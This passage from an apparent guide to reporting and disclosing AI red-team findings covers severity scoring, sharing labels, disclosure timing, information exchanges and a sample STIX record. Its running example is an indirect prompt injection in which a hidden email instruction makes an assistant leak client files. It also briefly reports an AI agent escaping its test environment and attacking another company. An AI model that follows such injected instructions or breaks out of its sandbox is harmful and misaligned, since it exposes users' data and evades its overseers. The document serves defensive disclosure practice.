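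Version 0.5 also contains arithmetic errors. In the tool-misuse example, the ten factor scores add up to 7.0, but OWASP gives the total as 8.5. With the correct total, the final score would be 8.0, not 8.7. The totals in the next three examples are also wrong. Software should do the addition to prevent such errors. Readers can find these ones only because OWASP printed every factor score.

In December 2025, OWASP also asked its contributors to rank the ten risks. The spread of the average ranks was only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but disagreement would also produce close averages, because random rankings would average out near the middle. The contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but OWASP's worked example of it has the lowest score of the ten.

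### Is a single number worth having?

A single number still lets a company sort hundreds of reports in seconds and set simple rules, such as requiring someone to look at every Critical finding the same day. MITRE's *CWE with Environmental CVSS Calculator* (2024) warns that without a common way to compare software flaws, engineering teams waste time on the wrong ones. Even an inconsistent score may be better than handling reports in the order they arrive.

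But MITRE wants that comparison to include the organisation's own environment, which a published score leaves out. A score of 8.5 could come from a serious flaw in a simple chatbot or a small flaw in a powerful agent, and these need different fixes. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in such cases, because fixing the original flaw would barely reduce the risk.

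The decimal point also makes the ratings look more accurate than they are. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent, since both are Critical. Yet it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because those scores fall in different bands. That distinction is hard to defend when one debatable metric can change the email attack's score by more than a point.

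AIVSS may also give so many findings high scores that it doesn't separate them well. It rates seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical, while CVSS rates three Critical. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate major risks and assumed no defences, so ordinary findings should score lower. But if most of a team's reports are still marked Critical, the rating will do little to help the team decide what to fix first.

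A shared report should include a severity band for quick sorting, but the recipient should base the final decision on the judgements behind that band. OWASP is working with partners to apply SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), an existing decision-tree method, to AI agents. SSVC produces an action suited to the organisation rather than another number.

### What to store

The report needs enough detail for a recipient to change one judgement and calculate the score again:

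| Field | Entry for the email attack |
| --- | --- |
| Technical impact | An outsider receives confidential files |
| Ease of attack | One email, no account; wording found with a test account |
| Likelihood in use | Worked in a test; no known real use |
| Harm in the assumed deployment | Exposure of client files; no physical danger |
| Deployment assumed | A law firm whose assistant reads outside mail, searches client files and sends without approval |
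| Scoring system and version | CVSS 4.0, base metrics only |
| Values and result | The full line of metric values; 7.1, High |
| Debatable choices | Attack requirements "None"; "Present" would give 6.0 |
| Rater and date | Red team, with the date of the rating |

If the team also uses AIVSS, it should add the version, all ten factor scores, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. A developer that disagrees can attach its own rating.

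A company with the same assistant but only public files could keep the technical description and lower the importance of confidentiality in the environmental metrics. A hospital might rate the harm higher because its files contain patients' records. If CVSS doesn't cover a finding, such as a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, the report should describe the harm in words and enter "not applicable" in the score field. It shouldn't enter 0.0, because a database would sort the finding to the bottom of the list.

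## Who should receive a report, and what should be withheld?

The developer of the email assistant needs the exact message that made it leak a file, but anyone else who obtains that message could send it to a real employee. A report therefore needs handling fields, which record who may read each part and when that changes:

| Field | What to enter | Email example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing level | A Traffic Light Protocol label for the whole report | AMBER |
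| Markings | A different label for any part that needs one | Attack message: AMBER+STRICT |
| Embargo | The date, time and time zone before which nobody may publish, and who can change it | 1 March 2027, 12:00 UTC; developer and red team together |
| Already public? | No, partly or fully, with the date and place | No |
| Others told | Every company or agency that has the report | CERT Coordination Center |
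| Reporter | Name, pseudonym or neither, and who may learn it | Named to the developer only |
| Forwarding | Who may receive the report without further permission | The supplier of the underlying model |
| Data removed | What kinds of data, and who removed them | Names and addresses; red team |

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that security teams use to limit how far a document travels:

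| Label | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Too strict a label can do harm by keeping the report from people who need it. If the red team marks the whole report RED, the person who opens it isn't allowed to show it to the engineer who could fix the assistant. Under AMBER+STRICT, the engineer can read it, but the developer can't pass it to customers who need to protect themselves. Under AMBER, the developer can share it with both the engineer and those customers.

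TLP is a convention without contractual force, and its labels have no end date, so a report needs separate fields for the embargo and for permission to forward. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's guidance on sharing information about attacks on AI, says that CISA may anonymise what it receives and pass it to companies, other parts of government and foreign partners, as far as the label allows. A red team that objects to any of these recipients should say so in the report. An analyst who pastes a RED report into a hosted chatbot for a summary has arguably shared it with the chatbot's provider.

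STIX can attach a label to a whole object or to a single field inside it. In the email case, the attack pattern could be GREEN and the advice to customers CLEAR, while the message stays AMBER+STRICT. The labels built into STIX 2.1 come from an older version of TLP that lacks AMBER+STRICT, so the team would need an extension to use it. Software that ignores the label will still pass on the message, so the public file shouldn't contain the message at all.

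### One finding, two versions

The red team can write the full report first and then cut it down for the public:

| Part | Developer's version | Public version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Full configuration, with the system prompt | Product, affected versions and the settings that make the attack possible |
| Attack message | Complete text, with the versions that failed | "An instruction hidden in an incoming email" |
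| Steps | Each step, with tool logs | The same steps in general terms |
| Evidence | All 60 transcripts and the test code | 18 successes in 60 attempts, and the archive's hash |
| Signs of attack | Exact log entries | The behaviour to look for |
| Defences | What the team tried, and how the attack got past it | What customers should change now |
| Accounts | Session identifiers and test accounts | None |

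The public version keeps the success rate because that figure helps a customer decide whether to switch off outgoing messages and is of little use to an attacker. Details of failed defences are more dangerous because they save an attacker the work of finding a way around those defences.

The public version also needs its own identifier. If the red team issued it as a new version of the full report, STIX software might replace the developer's copy with the shorter text. The red team can connect the two reports with a `derived-from` link.

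Removing personal data takes more than deleting names. A transcript may quote a client's letter, and a screenshot may show other messages at its edge. Replacing each person's name with a fixed label, such as "Employee 1", keeps the log readable. Replacing an email address with its hash doesn't hide it, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Automated checks can catch leftover addresses and passwords, but they will probably miss a client whom readers could identify from a lawsuit described in the report.

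The full report may contain the deploying company's file names or business rules, which the assistant's developer doesn't need to see. A red team working for that company should agree with it on what to remove before sending anything.

Anonymity can make a finding harder to reproduce. Developers want the session identifier, but it identifies the reporter's account, and even the exact time of a test may be enough to do so. A reporter who wants to stay anonymous may have to leave both out. A coordinator such as CERT can then pass the developer's questions to the reporter without revealing the reporter's identity.

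### Illegal material

Sexual imagery of children must stay out of every version of the report. Many countries make it a crime to create, possess or send such images, often including AI-generated ones, and good intentions are not a general defence. A RED label or an encrypted archive doesn't help, because the recipient still gets a copy and sending it is still distribution. The images can also show real children, and each new copy harms them again.

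Following the normal standards of evidence would make things worse here, because sixty trials could produce sixty illegal images and a developer who tried to reproduce the finding would produce more. A tester who comes across such material should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and contact the responsible authority or hotline, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The tester should also get instructions about any such material already on the computer.

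The report to the developer can include the product, the version, the time, and the fact that the authority has the case. It should leave out the prompt, because someone could use it to make more images. FLARE-AI stops its normal process for these cases, and other forms should do the same before they allow file uploads. A team planning to test a model's defences against this kind of request needs legal advice before it starts.

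### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the people who can fix a problem before telling the public. The developer confirms the problem and works on a fix, and both sides publish on an agreed date. If the developer doesn't reply, the finder can usually publish after a set period. CERT normally waits 45 days but can shorten or extend this.

The practice is about 30 years old. Cattell and colleagues note that it also protects finders, because following it shows good faith and helps them avoid legal conflict. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have such a process.

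Early AI cases did not fit the system well. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance's AI-based detector. CERT published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number. A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one. Researchers had collected the scores the filter gave to messages and used them to train a copy that an attacker could practise on. Cattell and colleagues consider the Proofpoint flaw the less clear-cut security problem of the two, because building a useful copy takes a great many scored examples.

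CISA now has a process that explicitly covers AI findings. It encourages partners to share information "early and often", mostly by email. Its checklist includes the attack prompt and the response that shows the attack worked. But CISA wants partners to send unpublished proofs of concept through its vulnerability form, because they are sensitive. A new prompt that works is a proof of concept, so a red team should submit it through the form rather than by email. CISA also excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics from its playbook, so a red team would have to report a biased or dangerous answer elsewhere.

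Developers don't always disclose promptly when the failure is their own. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An embargo without a firm end date would make such delays easier.

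### When a flaw affects several developers

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. As an invented example, if each organisation independently has a 5% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 14% with three recipients and about 46% with twelve. This risk is a reason to start with the companies that can protect the most people.

Recipients also don't all need the same details. In the invented transfer test, the original email worked on Assistant A and a reworded version worked on Assistant B. The developers of A and B should each get the message that works on their own product. The maker of Assistant C, which the team couldn't test, needs the method and a safe test with a dummy file. The supplier of the model behind A and C should also get a report, because it might be able to protect both products.

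Developers whose assistants share a vulnerability need one publication date, since an announcement about one assistant could lead attackers to try the same attack on another. But if everyone has to wait for the slowest company, the public can remain uninformed for months. A coordinator can set a fixed date and bring it forward if the attack leaks or someone starts using it.

A red team can't list everyone who should receive a report on an open-weight model. Thousands of people may have downloaded the model or built a new one from it, and the original developer doesn't know who they are. The red team can warn the developer and the site that hosts the model, but most users will learn about the flaw only from the public version of the report, so that version has to be useful by itself.

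### When no complete fix exists

Disclosure of an ordinary software vulnerability often ends with a patch. Cattell and colleagues point out that the remedy for a flaw in an AI model may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its intended use. The first two can take a long time and the third leaves the model unchanged, so an embargo that lasts until the developer has fixed the problem may never end.

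Separate dates for the public warning and the technical details work better than a single date for both. The warning can go out as soon as customers have something useful to do. In the email case, this might be ten days after the report, when the developer adds a setting that makes employees approve every message. On the later date, the red team should check whether publishing the technical details is still dangerous. If it decides to wait again, it should give a reason and a new date.

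The public warning should also include the results of any tests run after the change, so customers can decide whether to let the assistant keep its access to confidential files.

The developer and the finder may disagree about whether a flaw exists. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle such disputes. They also want developers to describe a model's purpose and limits in more detail, so that the panel can judge the model's behaviour against that description. This would be most useful for findings such as bias, which a developer can easily dismiss on statistical grounds. But a panel takes time to deliberate, so the embargo date should stand in the meantime unless the panel changes it.

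### Where a red team can share its findings

Telling one developer doesn't tell the rest of the industry. Five exchanges have tried to do this or plan to, though only three are in operation. The table shows their state in late 2026:

| Exchange | Who takes part | Content | Format | Proven use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit; a trusted group receives | Anonymised incidents and red-team exercises | Form based on STIX | Running since 2024, with no known usage figures |
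| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Not public | Signed in 2025, but outsiders can't see the exchanges |
| SAFE | Undecided | Incidents and near misses, and lessons from them | Undecided | None; still a proposal |
| AVID | Anyone can contribute or read | Vulnerabilities and reports | Public entries with AVID's own categories | 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports by March 2026 |
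| AI-ISAC, the US government's planned centre | Undecided | Threats to AI security | Undecided | None known |

MITRE (2024) developed its exchange with more than 15 companies. The partners it names include Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the security firm CrowdStrike, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Any organisation that submits an incident becomes a candidate for the trusted group that receives incidents submitted by others. This is a good incentive to report, because most companies would rather read about other companies' failures than describe their own.

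MITRE also runs a database for sharing aviation safety data. This is an encouraging precedent, although aviation reports seldom contain anything a reader could use in an attack. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing among MITRE's plans for that year. Without submission figures, it is hard to tell whether the plan worked.

The Frontier Model Forum includes the developers missing from MITRE's list. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members can change the models themselves, so a finding that reaches all of them could protect a very large number of users. But a university or a small company that builds on an open model gets no warning under this agreement. Outsiders also can't tell how often the members exchange findings.

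### The SAFE proposal

SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) is the most ambitious of the five. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA announced days after the attack on Hugging Face and which the non-profit Linux Foundation now runs. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comments on 4 August. Contributors include NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

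Under the draft, organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and reviewers would examine the whole system, including its tools, monitoring and human operators. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for everyone, and no single vendor would control the findings. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable part. He argues that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but that other companies with similar agents need to know about it.

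Red-team findings have much in common with these near misses, so SAFE would suit them well, but it needs separate deadlines for findings and incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets time limits for sharing information about incidents, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. That is reasonable if someone has already stolen the customers' files. If a red team has found an attack that nobody else knows, telling thousands of customers within three days could expose them before they have any protection.

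Membership is the larger problem, because members that mostly use other companies' models can describe failures but can't retrain those models. In October, the alliance's website listed more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford responded to doubts about the group by pointing to its size and to hundreds more companies waiting for approval, but he conceded that some members would always wonder whether sharing was good for their business.

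### AVID and the planned US centre

AVID is the easiest of the five to inspect because its entries are public. The totals in the table come from Krawczyk and colleagues, who conclude that the project is active, but not continuously. The totals are too small to show how common AI flaws are, and a company learns very little from finding no entries about its model.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies, usually from one industry, use ISACs to exchange information about threats. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, as reported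 in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been no sign of a launch since.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the centres that companies already belong to instead of creating a new one. This would suit a bank, which can report an attack on its assistant to people it already trusts. But the banks' centre would have to pass a finding about a widely used model to the centres for hospitals, energy companies and every other industry. A common format would help most when centres have to share findings this way.

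A report that lists "AI-ISAC" among its recipients should specify which one, because a separate body at the Kennedy Space Center launched under that name in October 2025 (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for yet another body, an AI threat fusion centre.

### Why Gold Eagle is different

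Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems find, not flaws in the AI systems themselves. For example, it can take a report of a bug that a model discovers in a web server. A finding that an email tricked an assistant into leaking files should go elsewhere, unless an AI tool discovered an ordinary software bug behind the leak.

The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, which checks reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute patches. Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon University that also receives FLARE-AI reports. Mondaq quotes CISA's advice to keep using VINCE directly for traditional disclosures. Ongoing attacks should be reported through the usual incident channels.

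The government launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 because AI tools had begun to overwhelm the people who maintain software. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. That monthly total is larger than AVID's entire public collection. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs.

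AI developers could soon have the same trouble with near-identical prompts, so exchanges for AI flaws will need a way to recognise duplicates before they need more contributors. Gold Eagle may not be worth copying yet. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises about it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

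### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies that share a finding take a legal risk. A customer might use the report in a lawsuit, a regulator might use it as evidence, and competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information. In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually abbreviated CISA 2015, which is distinct from the agency CISA.

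The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. If they follow its rules, they receive these protections, among others:

- Protection from liability for sharing the information.
- An exemption from antitrust law.
- Continued legal privilege and trade-secret protection for what they share.
- Exemption from freedom-of-information requests.
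- A ban on regulators using the information for enforcement.

Companies must also remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat, so the redaction that protects employees also helps companies qualify for the legal protection.

CISA's playbook states that the Act covers information about AI only if it counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. The malicious email, the address that received the files and the new approval setting probably qualify. A jailbreak is less certain to qualify, because a lawyer would have to argue that a model's safety training is a security control. AVID's report about a biased film rating almost certainly doesn't qualify, since there was no attack. An AI report could therefore contain both protected and unprotected facts, which is another reason to put them in separate fields.

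Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act for short periods:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Congress passes the Act, with a ten-year limit |
| 1 October 2025 | The Act lapses |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second lapse, a new law extends it until 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it until 11 December |

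Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal applied retroactively. But a company that shared information during a lapse couldn't have known Congress would do this.

On 23 November 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress had attached earlier extensions to government funding laws, but Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the funding talks as deadlocked on 20 November. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. One obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, who wanted the renewal to address free speech, according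 to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### How much does the law matter?

Industry groups warn that another lapse of the Act would threaten Gold Eagle. CNAS (2026) points out that the government's AI security plans depend heavily on the voluntary cooperation the Act makes possible.

The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Some companies said they would keep sharing, while others avoided the question (FDD, 2026). Companies with existing contracts and trusted contacts can probably manage a gap of a few weeks. But a new exchange such as SAFE has to persuade members to sign up, which is harder when the law may lapse within a month.

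Mondaq suggests that private exchanges may have to protect confidentiality through their own contracts. These could, for example, forbid members to use a finding in advertising against a rival, but they can't bind a regulator or customer who never signed them.

Legal protection also doesn't give a company a reason to share. A developer that reports a jailbreak has to write it up and risks embarrassment, while its competitors get a test they didn't have to develop. MITRE gives companies a reason by offering membership to contributors. The government is also considering national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, which a presidential task force discussed in November, according to CNA. A duty to report would work even on companies that gain nothing from sharing, but they might then send as little as the rules allow, which would be very little if most of the useful fields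 in the format were optional.

### Openness or secrecy?

People who favour openness can point out that secrecy protects only those inside the group. Thousands of companies use AI models without belonging to any exchange, and they can't defend themselves against an attack they have never heard of. Publication also puts pressure on developers. The escapes that came to light only because outsiders found them suggest that some companies would otherwise have stayed silent for longer. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* adds that defenders need systems they can inspect and adapt, and credits such openness with making the internet more secure. Attackers may well find the method without help, especially now that they can generate and test prompts automatically.

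The case for withholding is strongest for a working jailbreak prompt. Using one may take only copying and pasting, while a software exploit often takes skill. A published prompt may also work on models the red team never tested, and it may keep working on downloaded models that nobody will ever update, whereas patches eventually protect most users of ordinary software. Most companies that only use a model can't retrain it, so the exact wording helps them little more than a good description would.

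Neither side offers much data on how often attackers reuse published AI findings, but their arguments mostly concern different parts of the report. Small companies need to know which settings to change, and they can learn that without the text of the email. A red team should therefore publish the method, the affected products, the success rate and the defences by default, and give the working message only to people who will use it to test or fix a system. If a jailbreak produced instructions for a weapon, the public version should never include them, even after the developer has blocked the prompt.

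Withholding the message prevents independent researchers from checking a claim, and a developer could use "security" as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Giving vetted researchers access would help, provided someone other than the affected developer vets them.

Once criminals are using an attack, they already have its wording, so withholding it from security teams mostly protects the criminals. The red team should then end the embargo early and publish the signs that defenders can search for, along with as much of the wording as they need to recognise the attack.

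## What would a complete report look like?

Here is an example of a complete report on the email assistant. The product, dates and results are invented, and the example is not an adopted standard. The red team sends the report on 1 December 2026, 90 days before the embargo ends.

### Fields in three tiers

A first alert needs only facts that a tester has after one success:

| Field | Type | Example | Who needs it |
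| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | STIX identifier | `report--88888888…` | Coordinator |
| Origin | Test, real attack or accident | Test | All recipients |
| Reporter | Name, pseudonym or `withheld` | Example Red Team | Developer |
| Product and access route | Text | Assistant A, web version | Developer |
| Time of the attempt | Timestamp | 30 November 2026, 14:00 UTC | Developer |
| Behaviour | Text, expected and observed | Expected a summary; a dummy file reached an outside address | Developer |
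| Evidence | One complete log or transcript | Log of the successful attempt | Developer |
| Attempts so far | Number or `unknown` | 7 | Developer |
| Known misuse | Yes, none known or `unknown` | None known | Deploying company |
| Already public? | No, partly or fully | No | Coordinator |
| Sharing level | Traffic Light Protocol label | AMBER | All recipients |

That is five more required fields than FLARE-AI has, but testing software can fill in the identifier, the time, the log and the number of attempts.

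A confirmed finding adds these:

| Field | Type | Example | Who needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | A value or status for each setting | Sends without approval; model `unknown` | Developer |
| Systems | Affected, unaffected and untested | A affected; C untested | Other developers |
| Method | ATLAS identifier and release | AML.T0051.001, release 2026.07 | Other developers, researchers |
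| Prerequisites | Conditions someone can check | Assistant reads outside mail | Deploying company |
| Steps | Ordered list, each observed or possible | Five steps, all observed | Developer |
| Result | Successes, attempts and interval | 18 of 60; 19.9% to 42.5% | Developer, deploying company |
| Baseline | Successes and attempts | 0 of 60 | Developer |
| Grader | Description and error rates | Script; no errors in 60 logs | Developer, researchers |
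| Independent repeat | Name or role | Second tester | Coordinator |
| Severity | Scoring system, values and score | CVSS 4.0; 7.1 | Developer |
| Signs in logs | Conditions, or `none known` | Outside mail read, files searched, data sent | Security team |
| Advice | Text | Turn off outgoing messages | Deploying company |
| Clean-up | Text and date | Test emails deleted, 30 November | Deploying company |
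| Embargo | Timestamp | 1 March 2027, 12:00 UTC | All recipients |

The clean-up field follows MITRE's advice that red teams remove test accounts, altered data and planted instructions after an exercise. A test email left in a shared mailbox could set off the attack weeks later.

Other fields apply only to particular attacks:

| Field | Attack | Type | Example | Who needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
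| Size of the change | Evasion | Number and norm | 0.2, L∞ | Developer |
| Share of data altered | Poisoning | Percentage | 0.1% of documents | Developer |
| Queries and cost | Extraction | Number and amount | 40,000 queries, $150 | Developer |
| Policy broken | Jailbreak | Text | Ban on weapons instructions | Developer |
| File hash | Malicious model file | SHA-256 | 64 characters | Security team |
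| Delay before acting | Agent attack that waits | Duration | Two days | Security team |
| Wording | Transfer to another model | Reused or adapted | Adapted | Other developers |

### The finding as a STIX record

The JSON below contains the core of the confirmed finding. Its identifiers use repeated digits so that they are easy to follow, whereas a real team would generate random ones. The file does not include the attack message.

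```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--99999999-9999-4999-8999-999999999999",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "identity", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Example Red Team",
      "identity_class": "organization",
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"]
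    },
    {
      "type": "extension-definition", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "extension-definition--22222222-2222-4222-8222-222222222222",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "AI red-team finding (illustration)",
      "schema": "Adds test runs to vulnerabilities, handling fields to reports, and a basis and reviewer to relationships.",
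      "version": "0.1.0",
      "extension_types": ["property-extension"],
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--613f2e26-407d-48c7-9eca-b8e91df99dc9"]
    },
    {
      "type": "vulnerability", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "vulnerability--33333333-3333-4333-8333-333333333333",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
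      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Assistant A follows instructions hidden in incoming email",
      "description": "An outsider can make the assistant send company files to an outside address.",
      "confidence": 95,
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"],
      "extensions": {
        "extension-definition--22222222-2222-4222-8222-222222222222": {
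          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "cvss_vector": "CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N",
          "test_runs": [
            {
              "run_id": "run-1",
              "tested_at": "2026-11-30T14:00:00.000Z",
              "run_by": "Second tester",
              "product": "Assistant A, web version",
              "model_snapshot": "unknown",
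              "temperature": "default",
              "tools": ["read-mail", "search-files", "send-mail"],
              "approval_required": false,
              "attempts": 60,
              "sends_tried": 18,
              "successes": 18,
              "baseline_attempts": 60,
              "baseline_successes": 0,
              "grader": "Script; a person read all 60 logs",
              "evidence_hashes": {
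                "SHA-256": "a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4a1b2c3d4"
              }
            }
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "attack-pattern", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "attack-pattern--44444444-4444-4444-8444-444444444444",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
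      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Hidden instruction in an incoming email",
      "kill_chain_phases": [
        { "kill_chain_name": "mitre-atlas", "phase_name": "execution" }
      ],
      "external_references": [
        {
          "source_name": "mitre-atlas",
          "external_id": "AML.T0051.001",
          "description": "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, ATLAS release 2026.07"
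        }
      ],
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--34098fce-860f-48ae-8e50-ebd3cc5e41da"]
    },
    {
      "type": "course-of-action", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "course-of-action--55555555-5555-4555-8555-555555555555",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
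      "name": "Turn off outgoing messages",
      "description": "Remove the assistant's permission to send email.",
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--613f2e26-407d-48c7-9eca-b8e91df99dc9"]
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "relationship--66666666-6666-4666-8666-666666666666",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
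      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "relationship_type": "targets",
      "source_ref": "attack-pattern--44444444-4444-4444-8444-444444444444",
      "target_ref": "vulnerability--33333333-3333-4333-8333-333333333333",
      "confidence": 95,
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"],
      "extensions": {
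        "extension-definition--22222222-2222-4222-8222-222222222222": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "basis": "run-1, tool logs of the 18 successes",
          "reviewed_by": "Second tester"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "relationship--77777777-7777-4777-8777-777777777777",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
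      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "relationship_type": "mitigates",
      "source_ref": "course-of-action--55555555-5555-4555-8555-555555555555",
      "target_ref": "vulnerability--33333333-3333-4333-8333-333333333333",
      "confidence": 70,
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"],
      "extensions": {
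        "extension-definition--22222222-2222-4222-8222-222222222222": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "basis": "Reasoning only; not tested",
          "reviewed_by": "Second tester"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "report", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "report--88888888-8888-4888-8888-888888888888",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--11111111-1111-4111-8111-111111111111",
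      "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Assistant A can send company files to outsiders",
      "report_types": ["vulnerability"],
      "published": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
      "object_refs": [
        "vulnerability--33333333-3333-4333-8333-333333333333",
        "attack-pattern--44444444-4444-4444-8444-444444444444",
        "course-of-action--55555555-5555-4555-8555-555555555555",
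        "relationship--66666666-6666-4666-8666-666666666666",
        "relationship--77777777-7777-4777-8777-777777777777"
      ],
      "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"],
      "extensions": {
        "extension-definition--22222222-2222-4222-8222-222222222222": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "origin": "red-team-test",
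          "finding_status": "confirmed",
          "embargo_until": "2027-03-01T12:00:00.000Z"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The file is kept short by including an attack pattern for only one of the five steps. It also leaves out several fields from the tables, such as the signs in logs. A full version would add the missing fields and attack patterns for the other four steps.

### What the links mean

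| Link | What it connects | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `targets` | Attack pattern to vulnerability | The hidden instruction exploits this flaw |
| `mitigates` | Course of action to vulnerability | Turning off outgoing messages reduces the risk |
| `object_refs` | Report to five objects | These objects describe one finding |
| `created_by_ref` | Objects to the red team | Who wrote them and may change them |
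| `external_references` | Attack pattern to ATLAS | The public name of the method |
| `object_marking_refs` | Each object to a sharing label | Who may read it |
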